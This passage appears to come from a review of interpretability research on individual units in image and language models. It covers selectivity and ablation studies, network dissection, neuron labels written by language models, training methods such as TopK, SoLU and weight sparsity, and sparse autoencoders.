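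Leavitt and Morcos then used the same method to test networks on altered images. According to a summary by Ranadive and colleagues, increasing selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes, while reducing it made them more robust to changes that occur naturally.

### Selective units at the start of training

Ranadive and colleagues studied the early stages of training ResNet-50 on ImageNet to look for a reason why networks learn selective units if they don't need them. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell again in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers.

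They then applied the selectivity penalty to the early and middle layers at different points in training. A strong penalty from the start reduced accuracy throughout. The same penalty made little difference if it began after the first epoch. When the researchers started with the penalty and later removed it, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. Encouraging extra selectivity early in training did not help.

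Removing selective units also did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, although this was less clear in one group of middle layers. Even in those early epochs, removing random units did more harm. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from a stage when they were useful. They suggest that a new network behaves almost like a linear one, so its later layers can use class information from the early layers as a crude shortcut. The activity of early and late layers was much more similar at the start of training, but this doesn't establish that the selective units provided the shortcut.

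The harm might also come from disrupting a fragile stage of training rather than from losing selectivity. A control that penalized some other property of the units equally strongly during the first epoch would help distinguish these explanations.

If the remnant explanation is right, training can leave selective units in a network that no longer depends on them. Martin's memory experiments showed that random starting weights could also produce selective units before any training. In both cases, an investigator could describe a unit's response correctly but wrongly assume that the trained network needs the unit.

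### Importance and the accuracy of a label

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, suggest that studying class selectivity in single units may be a "red herring" for understanding how a network works. The evidence supports part of this claim, since selectivity is a poor guide to how much a network depends on a unit. Counting a network's local codes therefore doesn't tell us how many important parts it has.

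However, a weak correlation between selectivity and importance doesn't make a unit's label false. If a unit in Martin's network is correctly labeled "automobile", automobiles should activate it more than other things do. Removing the unit without loss shows only that the network doesn't need it. To refute the label, an investigator would have to find automobiles that don't activate the unit or other things that do. The success of networks trained to have low selectivity doesn't refute the labels of units in an ordinary network either, because the two networks may solve the same problem in different ways.

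Most of these studies also measured selectivity for the classes in the dataset. Morcos and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to units selective for other features. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites work by Ukita, who found that removing units selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective ones. An edge detector, like the pet-collar unit in Martin's example, can have a low selectivity score for every class and still matter.

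The evidence from language models is mixed. Leavitt and Morcos report one study in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective units. Another study removed a well-known unit that responds to whether a text is positive or negative, and the network could still recognise sentiment almost as well.

Leavitt and Morcos argue that claims about units should be specific enough for a test to prove them wrong. They object that striking pictures of a unit's preferred input encourage people to assume that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network. Their example of a weak hypothesis is that researchers should find selective units if feature selectivity matters. Finding some proves little, because they might exist by chance or have no function.

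A stronger hypothesis predicts what happens when units are removed. If a network uses curve-selective units, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective units should reduce it more. Leavitt and Morcos compare this with a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves mainly in combinations of units. In that case, removing a curve-selective combination should reduce accuracy more than removing a single unit.

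Redundancy complicates this test. If a network has five copies of a curve detector, removing any one of them might do little damage, even though the network needs at least some of them. The single-unit test could also favour the rival hypothesis for the wrong reason, because removing a combination might disable all five copies at once. For a network trained with heavy dropout, a fairer test would remove every unit labelled "bus" together, then compare the damage to performance on buses and on other classes with the damage from removing the same number of random units.

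Zhou and colleagues came close to this test. Removing the five conv5 units that mattered most for a class cut its accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten cut it by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. But they chose each unit because removing it reduced the class's accuracy the most. The experiment therefore shows that a class can depend heavily on a few units, but not that the units' labels would have identified them.

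## Testing explanations of units in image and language models

Researchers usually label a unit by running a large collection of inputs through the network, picking out the few dozen that activate the unit most, and naming what they have in common. People used to do the naming, but language models now often do it. Researchers should then test whether the label predicts how the unit responds to inputs that weren't used to choose it. Many studies have skipped this test, so their labels are based on a tiny part of each unit's behaviour.

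### A label that fits only the top examples

Suppose an investigator shows a network 1,000 pictures, of which 50 contain a bus and 200 contain something yellow. The ten pictures that most strongly activate one unit all show yellow school buses, so the investigator labels the unit "bus". The table gives the unit's response to all 1,000 pictures.

| Activation | Pictures | With a bus | With something yellow |
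|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 12 | 38 |
| 2 | 150 | 18 | 120 |
| 0 | 800 | 10 | 32 |

Of the 200 pictures that activate the unit, only 40 contain a bus, but 168 contain something yellow. The correlation with the unit's activation is 0.49 for "bus" and 0.69 for "yellow". The top ten pictures can't show which label is better, because both labels fit all of them.

Even a test on new pictures can favour the label "bus" for a unit that responds to yellow. Suppose the investigator mixes ten new pictures of school buses that activate the unit strongly with ten random pictures, and asks someone who knows only the label to pick out the strong ones. With "bus", this person classifies all ten strong pictures and, on average, 9.5 of the random ones correctly, an accuracy of 97.5%. With "yellow", accuracy is only 90%, because on average two of the random pictures contain something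 yellow. A fair test needs to include lemons and red buses, or pictures that activate the unit moderately.

The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet's fc6 layer has the same problem. Almost all the photographs that activate it most strongly show Monarchs, but figures from Gale and colleagues imply that roughly 125,000 photographs activate it to some degree, of which only about 1% show Monarchs.

### Network dissection

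Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling of units in image classifiers. They assembled pictures in which people had marked about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects, in most cases pixel by pixel. The method then takes each convolutional unit in turn:

1. It finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the pictures.
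2. It marks the regions of each picture where the unit exceeds this level.
3. For every concept, it computes the intersection over union of the marked regions and the regions labelled with the concept, measured by area.
4. It gives the unit the label with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

A score of 0.04 is a low threshold. If the marked regions and the concept each cover 0.5% of the pictures, about 8% of the marked area shows the concept at that score. That is 15 times the share expected by chance, but the unit still responds mostly to other things. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of the networks.

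To check the labels, people looked at 15 pictures for each unit in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes, with the most activating regions highlighted. They agreed with labels from an earlier human study for 194 of the 256 units in conv5. For those units, a second group accepted 91% of the human labels and 71% of the automatic ones. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because the collection had few labels for simple patterns.

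The human check tests only whether a label describes the regions that activated a unit most, because people saw no others. The overlap score comes closer to testing whether the label predicts the unit's responses, since it falls when the unit responds to other things or fails to respond to the labeled concept. But it counts only the strongest 0.5% of responses, and it uses the same pictures to choose and score each label. Picking the best of 1,200 labels this way will make some units look more interpretable than they are.

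Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the activity of conv5, which made each new "unit" a mixture of all the old ones. The number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, although the next layer could undo the rotation and classify every picture as before. Concepts therefore line up with AlexNet's units far more than expected by chance. AlexNet normally has no dropout in conv5, so this alignment doesn't depend on dropout in the same layer.

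### Dissection with and without dropout

A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), compared training with and without dropout. The network without dropout had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Networks trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance. Batch normalisation reduced the number of detectors considerably. The researchers suspect that its rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its features away from single units.

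This result seems to conflict with the ablation study by Zhou and colleagues, in which dropout sharply reduced the number of interpretable units in conv5. But they added dropout to conv5 itself, whereas the dissection study presumably removed AlexNet's usual dropout, which is in the later layers fc6 and fc7. Dropout may spread features over more units in the layer where it is applied while encouraging earlier layers to detect whole objects. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, which would require measuring every layer while moving dropout from one to the next.

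Gale and colleagues' human test had no comparison of this kind, and later studies of explanations in image and language models don't seem to have one either. The direct evidence on dropout and unit labels therefore comes from a few versions of AlexNet, and the direction of the effect depends on where dropout was applied.

### Feature visualisation and human judgement

Feature visualisation creates an image for a unit instead of searching for one. A program starts with an arbitrary image and changes it step by step to increase the unit's activation. For their human test, Gale and colleagues used a version in which a second network keeps the images realistic. They made 3,299 grids, each with 100 images for one unit. Five or six volunteers looked at each grid and said whether its images had an object, animal or place in common.

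Volunteers answered yes 71% of the time for output units, but 22% for units in conv5 and 21% for units in fc6. When at least 80% of volunteers said yes for an output unit, the object they named matched the unit's class 95% of the time. The method therefore works fairly well when a unit has a known meaning, which makes the poor results for hidden units more credible.

Bau and colleagues' raters accepted labels for three-quarters of conv5 units, while Gale and colleagues' volunteers agreed on an object for fewer than 5%. But Gale and colleagues told volunteers to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, which would rule out many units that Bau and colleagues counted. The networks were also trained on different pictures, and one test used real photographs while the other used generated images.

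Gale and colleagues then examined the units with the highest dissection scores for "bus" in three other networks. On average, pictures of buses activated these units more than other pictures did, but none of the units reached a precision of 0.75, the standard for an object detector. A unit may still be a poor detector of an object even when the label for that object closely matches the regions that activate the unit most.

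A description of an image generated by feature visualisation may fail to predict the unit's response to real pictures, because an optimiser can produce images unlike any photograph. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which feature visualisation produces an arbitrary picture unrelated to how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. They also found that unaltered networks process generated images very differently from natural ones.

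*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people can predict what activates a unit. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The study collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine models. Units in models that were larger or trained on more data were no easier to predict, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014. The test used images from the two ends of each unit's activation range, so a participant could do well with a label like "bus" in the example above.

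### Labels that change with the dataset

With text, the choice of inputs can mislead researchers in even more ways. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined units in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. Within any one collection of text, the sentences that activated a unit most strongly often had an obvious pattern, but the pattern changed with the collection. In one collection, unit 221 seemed to respond to the meanings of song titles. In another, made up of 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the sentences that activated it most had nothing to do with song titles.

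*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey of this research, reports that each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The BERT researchers attribute this to the geometry of the model's activity and to the narrow range of possible sentences that each dataset covers. In the bus example, a dataset with no lemons or sunflowers would make "bus" look like an excellent label. The researchers recommend testing every label's predictions on several datasets, a test that many of the labels failed.

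BERT's developers trained it with 10% dropout, so light dropout doesn't prevent the illusion. We can't tell whether dropout makes the illusion stronger or weaker without comparing BERT to a version trained without dropout.

### Descriptions written by language models

Labelling by hand is too slow for models with hundreds of thousands of units. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 units of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. GPT-4 first read passages that strongly activated a unit and wrote a short description of the unit. It then received only the description and new passages, and estimated the unit's activation at every token. The description's score was based on the correlation between the estimated and real activations.

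Most of the descriptions did badly on this test of prediction. Just over 1,000 units, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), puts the share of interpretable units in that project at about 1.7% by its most generous measure. Huang and colleagues applied their own tests to the descriptions in which GPT-4 had the most confidence. These had high error rates, and changing the units' activations had little or none of the effect that the descriptions implied.

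Results for current models are much better. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of units. AI agents ran experiments on individual units and wrote the descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- Using only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy.
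- The researchers replaced a unit's strong activations with values estimated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the unit, as a share of what the method could possibly repair.
- A model that read the description could write text that activated the unit more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least impressive, because the wrong label in the bus example scored 97.5% on the same kind of test. Writing text that excites a unit shows that the description contains something the unit responds to, but it can't rule out that the unit also responds to other things. The replacement test is the best of the three because the estimates have to be accurate enough for the rest of the model to use. It tests prediction and, to some extent, use, but only for strong activations.

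Tigges and colleagues argue for concentrating on strong activations. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert groups to zero on every pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If a network hardly uses a unit's weak responses, a label that doesn't cover them may still describe the responses that matter. This is a reasonable reply to the objection about the Monarch unit, but it needs testing in each network, and nobody has tested it in AlexNet.

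The argument also looks weaker when extended to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In four families of ordinary language models, larger models needed more units for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the Qwen model, Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one group of units that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included this group, the share of units kept under the original rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

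These figures measure how many units are active in an important way, not whether their descriptions are correct. Even if every description were correct, explaining a prediction of the largest Gemma model by reading units would mean reading hundreds of thousands of them for each token.

### Describing what a unit contributes

Most labels describe what activates a unit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also examine how a unit affects the model's output. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in unrelated text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the unit doesn't mention John. The unit looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, although its effect on the output is easy to describe.

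Shone and Dunlap estimate that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is weaker than claiming that 99% of units are monosemantic, because a unit could contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated concept in another. They tested their hypotheses by switching units off and by moving the units' outputs to other layers, so their evidence covers how the model uses units as well as how the units can be described. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, but that these units generally represent related concepts.

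### How many meanings a unit has

The number of meanings a unit has depends on which inputs an investigator includes and when two meanings count as one. Gupta and Kumar tried to automate this judgement with their index for ResNet-50. For each unit, the index sorts the 50 most activating image patches into groups and multiplies three scores: how well separated the groups are, how well they match the dataset's classes, and how clearly CLIP, a model that relates images to text, can give each group its own name. The index adjusts each score by comparing it with a random baseline.

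In the last block of layers, the index separated real units from the baseline with a score of 0.987, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But the first component alone scored 1.000, which a baseline that leaves every distance unchanged cannot explain. The rankings are also unstable. The ranking from 40 patches had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking from 50, and scores for how distinct the names were agreed only weakly between two versions of CLIP's text component (0.21).

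Units in the last block scored higher than those in the block before, which Gupta and Kumar interpret as greater polysemanticity. But a unit that responds to dogs in general would also score higher if its patches fell into groups by breed, because the groups would match the dataset's classes well even though "dog" covers them all. Later layers may therefore score higher just because their units respond to more recognisable objects.

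For ten units with high scores, Gupta and Kumar also replaced the most activating patch in an image with other patches. A patch from the same group increased the unit's activation, but one from the other group reduced it. They take this as evidence that the groups are real. The reduction is surprising, though, because the patches in both groups came from the unit's strongest responses, and a unit that responds to two things should respond well to either. It may have occurred because the unit's response depends on how a patch fits its surroundings. The experiment tests what activates a unit, but not how the network uses it.

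Cammarata's essay is more optimistic about language models. It treats the positive and negative sides of each unit's activation as separate "poles". From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In Cammarata's view, many apparent extra meanings grow out of the first during training. For example, one unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

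Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing, the same difficulty that Plaut and McClelland raised about grandmother cells. Someone who looks for a connection between two meanings may also find one in most cases. Watching a unit change during training is a better check, because it can show whether the second meaning developed from the first. The 90% figure is a judgement about descriptions, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it.

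### Raw units as a basis for tracing computations

A transcoder is a second model trained to imitate one layer using rarely active features. Some of these features correspond to single units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies such features and tests whether each unit's activation predicts when its feature is active. The median score was at least 0.977, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test does not check whether any description of the feature or unit is correct.

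In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared raw units with learned features for tracing computations. They looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They fixed everything outside a circuit at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. They also removed the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared.

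About 200 units were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, roughly the same number as with features from sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because they measured a layer's output after its final weights had mixed the units together. Circuits made from the units' own activations were about 100 times smaller than those made from the mixed outputs. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the privileged basis that the activation function creates.

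These tests show that the model uses the units, but not what the units mean. A second experiment addressed both. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found 257 important units. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

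Changing a single unit from the "say a capital" group could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions. Claims about how a model uses a unit require this kind of evidence. But the researchers chose the 23 units for their clear descriptions and selected the strength of the change for each group, so the result doesn't show how reliable descriptions are in general.

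A unit's label can be useful without explaining a whole computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose units by their descriptions and effects and used them to detect harmful text, a practical test of prediction. These units generally did better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the units' output directions to a model's activity, which tests whether the directions have the expected effect, steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods.

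In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of units without deciding in advance what each group should do. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded which units most influenced each prediction, and grouped units that kept appearing together. On new prompts, they tested whether removing a group changed the prediction and whether the group could replace all the other feed-forward units in the same layers. For 10.3% of prompts, some group passed both tests in at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

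One group of six units promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the whole group passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". To check the label in the other direction, the researchers used 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. Removing the six units changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by an average of 0.42, from an average starting value of 0.57. Keeping these six and four units that are almost always important, while removing the other 86,006 feed-forward units in those layers, changed it by an average of only 0.08. These results support the label both as a prediction of when the group matters and as an account of what it does.

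The six units also partly duplicate one another. Shilov and colleagues measured how far the prediction shifted from the original. With the rest of those layers' feed-forward units still removed, the shift was 0.06 when all six were present and 4.56 when none were. Removing any one of the six, even the one that worked best alone, left the shift between 0.06 and 0.07. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the shift from 0.05 to 7.37.

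Removing the "an" units one at a time would therefore hide their role, as it can hide the role of units that dropout has duplicated. But developers generally train large language models without dropout. If that is true of Llama-3.1-8B, this kind of redundancy can arise without dropout, so duplicate units in a network are not evidence that dropout produced them.

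## Training methods that aim at readable units

Several training methods aim directly at units that carry one feature each, whereas dropout, if it makes units more readable, does so as a side effect. Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity reduced their classifiers' accuracy. The methods below instead limit how many units can be active, how many connections each unit has, or how much neighbouring units differ. Their results indicate how much training can improve readability, and with what drawbacks.

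### A limit on active units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models, and its feed-forward layers contain the hidden units. In each of these layers the researchers added a step after the rectified linear function:

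output = V_out × TopK(ReLU(V_in × x))

V_in and V_out are the weights into and out of the layer. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The main model has five layers of 8,192 hidden units each, and at most eight units per layer, about 0.1%, are active for any token.

The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen units by having GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the text that activated it most. GPT-4o-mini then used each description to distinguish ten new examples that activated the unit from ten that did not, a task on which guessing would score 0.5.

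| Model | Hidden units per layer | Limit on active units | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same prediction error | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The sparse model's score is 43% higher than that of the dense model with the same prediction error. Removing the limit but keeping the width lowers the score to 0.667, so most of the gain comes from the limit. The cost is that the sparse model needs eight times as many hidden units to predict text equally well. Across 35 models with different widths and limits, the prediction error roughly followed

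error = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of hidden units per layer divided by 256. By this formula, tightening the limit from 64 active units to eight takes about 2.3 times the width to keep the error the same.

A test against random examples can make a wrong label look good, as with the yellow unit labelled "bus". All 35 models also used the same random seed, so the study doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

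Some evidence indicates that the model uses the units as their labels suggest. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model normally gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 of its 40,960 hidden units working, it kept 95% of that probability. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 units or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the next word's probability. Forcing a hunger unit to a strongly negative value in the prompt about Jack made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely.

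### How a limit differs from noise

Limiting how many units can be active at once discourages duplicate units. Suppose five units all respond to loud sounds. If only eight units can be active, these five leave room for only three others whenever a story mentions a bang. Dropout, by contrast, encourages duplicates because they reduce the variance it causes.

Dropout and TopK also choose the active units differently. In a layer of 8,192 units, 90% dropout leaves about 819 active, chosen at random regardless of the input. TopK keeps the units that respond most strongly to the input, so a unit affects the output, and training adjusts its weights, only when it outranks almost every other unit in the layer. This changes the code directly and encourages units to specialise. Dropout adds noise, which a network can absorb with either clean copies or units that mix features. The equalising penalty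 in the linear model favours neither.

But limiting how many units can be active at once doesn't guarantee that each unit responds to only one feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained models in which only one unit could be active at a time and still found polysemantic units. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off unit and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the unit responds only to A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but gives three tokens equal probability the rest of the time, so its average cross-entropy is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit responds to both A and B, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, and its predictions are better on average, with a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.69.

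The result depends on the loss function, because under squared error both codes have the same loss, 0.5. Language models train on cross-entropy, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture could not make them fully monosemantic.

A score of 0.866 is compatible with this, since many of the sparse model's units could still be mixed. But the problem should be less severe when there are plenty of units. With four units, the model in the example could give each feature its own unit and make no errors. A very wide layer trained on simple stories is closer to that case than an ordinary layer trained on varied text.

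To test what happens when units are scarce, Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary, dense layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has 8,192. On average, 80% of a dense unit's association with the sparse layer was spread over about 150 of its units. The four sparse units most closely tied to one dense unit had unrelated roles, such as predicting parts of the body after "own" and expressions of time after "upon".

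### Softmax linear units and hidden features

An earlier method changed the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, used

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. A softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each input by its share, so four units with inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 have outputs of roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. A feature that gives one unit an input of 4 and the others 0 passes through almost unchanged, while a feature that gives all four units an input of 1 shrinks to a quarter in each. SoLU therefore discourages spreading a feature over several units, whereas dropout encourages it.

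Members of the team compared these models with ordinary ones of the same size. They spent a minute or two on each of 60 units per model, without knowing which model a unit came from, and counted a unit as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of units were interpretable, compared with about 35% in the ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figure was 42%, compared with 33% in the ordinary one, a difference of about five units out of 60 that could easily be chance.

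On its own, the new function made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activity before passing it on. But this step can also restore features that the function had shrunk because they were spread over many units. The evaluators looked only at activity before normalisation, so they would have missed such features.

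To check, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalisation than before it. The check was informal and covered only one unit, and the researcher knew which examples were which. Still, the result supports Elhage and colleagues' warning that the method may make some features readable while hiding others, and give people a false sense that they understand them all.

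They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a unit's strongest examples reveal little about its weaker responses, especially when researchers try to make the strong responses clean. Dropout carries the same risk, since the number of readable units could rise while hard-to-read features move into weak activity or combinations of units.

### Fewer connections between units

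In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections between units. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each hidden unit had only a few input and output connections, which made it difficult to spread a concept over many units. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations, so the results don't come from sparse weights alone.

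The researchers measured the size of circuits rather than scoring individual units. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other component fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar prediction error. One circuit, which closes a quotation with the right kind of mark, uses 12 components and nine connections. One of its components detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double.

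The strongest evidence for trusting the circuit comes from a prediction about new inputs. The circuit tracks nested lists by averaging the number of opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model fail to detect that it was inside a nested list. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

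These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Some of their components also remained polysemantic, particularly in circuits for harder tasks.

A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found smaller circuits in most comparisons, but it casts doubt on the search used to find them, though not on training with sparse weights. The search found a circuit of about 30 components for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, compared with about ten for the sensible version with "he" and "she". One component responded to male names in the full model but to female names once the search had removed everything outside the circuit, so a label based on the reduced model could be wrong for the full one.

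In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by testing single weights. They set a weight to zero, found the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the effect, restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%, and the rule covered at most half of the text. The last column of the table counts only weights whose rules passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

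| Model | Rules that passed on the original text | Rules that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, trained on Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, same architecture, trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison. The sparse model had less than twice the dense model's share of readable weights, both on the original text and on a single new sample (17.2% versus 9.0%). Its share was more than six times as large only when rules had to pass reliably across ten samples, which few of the dense model's rules did. Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the remaining weights had no reliable short rule.

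### Training neighbouring units to be alike

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, arranged units on a two-dimensional grid and penalised differences between neighbours:

loss = classification error + α × Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum covers every pair of neighbouring units, and wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of the two units in a pair. The researchers trained three image classifiers on 100 categories at each value of α.

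To test causal effects, the researchers took the 16 units that a category activated most and copied their activations into the network while it processed a picture from another category. Without the penalty, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units. With the penalty at α = 1, the ratio was 2.79. But single units became no more selective. On a scale where 1 means a unit responds to only one category, average selectivity was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6% with the penalty.

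Ranka and colleagues describe the 16 units as spatial clusters but chose them by activity rather than position. These units were only 6% closer together on the grid with the penalty than without it. The larger effect may come partly from redundancy, since units with similar weights push the output in the same direction and their contributions add up. The selectivity score could also miss units that had become cleaner detectors of textures or parts shared by many categories.

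A training method can concentrate influence in a group of units without making the individual units easier to label. Dropout could have a similar effect if it produced groups of redundant units that each respond to more than one category. Removing such a group would have a large effect on one category, even though no unit in the group responded only to that category.

### Splitting units after training

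Another approach leaves the network as it is and looks for cleaner components in its activity. Sparse autoencoders, which Bereska and colleagues used to count features, compute a list of features f from a layer's activations x and then rebuild x from it:

f = ReLU(W_e × (x − b_d) + b_e), and then x′ = W_d × f + b_d

Training the autoencoder reduces the squared difference between the hidden activations x and their reconstruction x′, plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations f. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a language model with 512 hidden units, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they report that the typical feature was interpretable.

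A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's activity only approximately, so putting the rebuilt activity back into the network usually lowers accuracy. Its features may also differ from the ones the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on their sparse model, where each layer's output is by construction a sum of the output directions of at most eight units. They gave an autoencoder the right number of features and the right limit on activity. The average similarity between each unit's direction and the closest one the autoencoder found was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which imitates the whole layer instead of rebuilding its output, reached 0.709.

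Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show mathematically why an autoencoder can fail to recover features. Suppose two features with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 push the same unit in opposite directions, so that its activation is 0.2. The autoencoder in their model then recovers strengths of 0.2 and 0. They prove that it fully recovers features if they are so rare that two almost never occur together, but not in general.

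Limiting the number of active features can make them more monosemantic, and adding a penalty can help further. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained autoencoders that kept only the K strongest features. In one image model, the average monosemanticity score rose from 0.16 to 0.35 as K fell from 128 to 32. At K = 32, also penalising the activity of features outside the top K raised the score to 0.47, with no loss in reconstruction.

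*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits units without approximation. The method collects the inputs that activate a unit most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to each response. It groups responses with similar contributions, creates a subunit for each group, and divides the original weights among the subunits.

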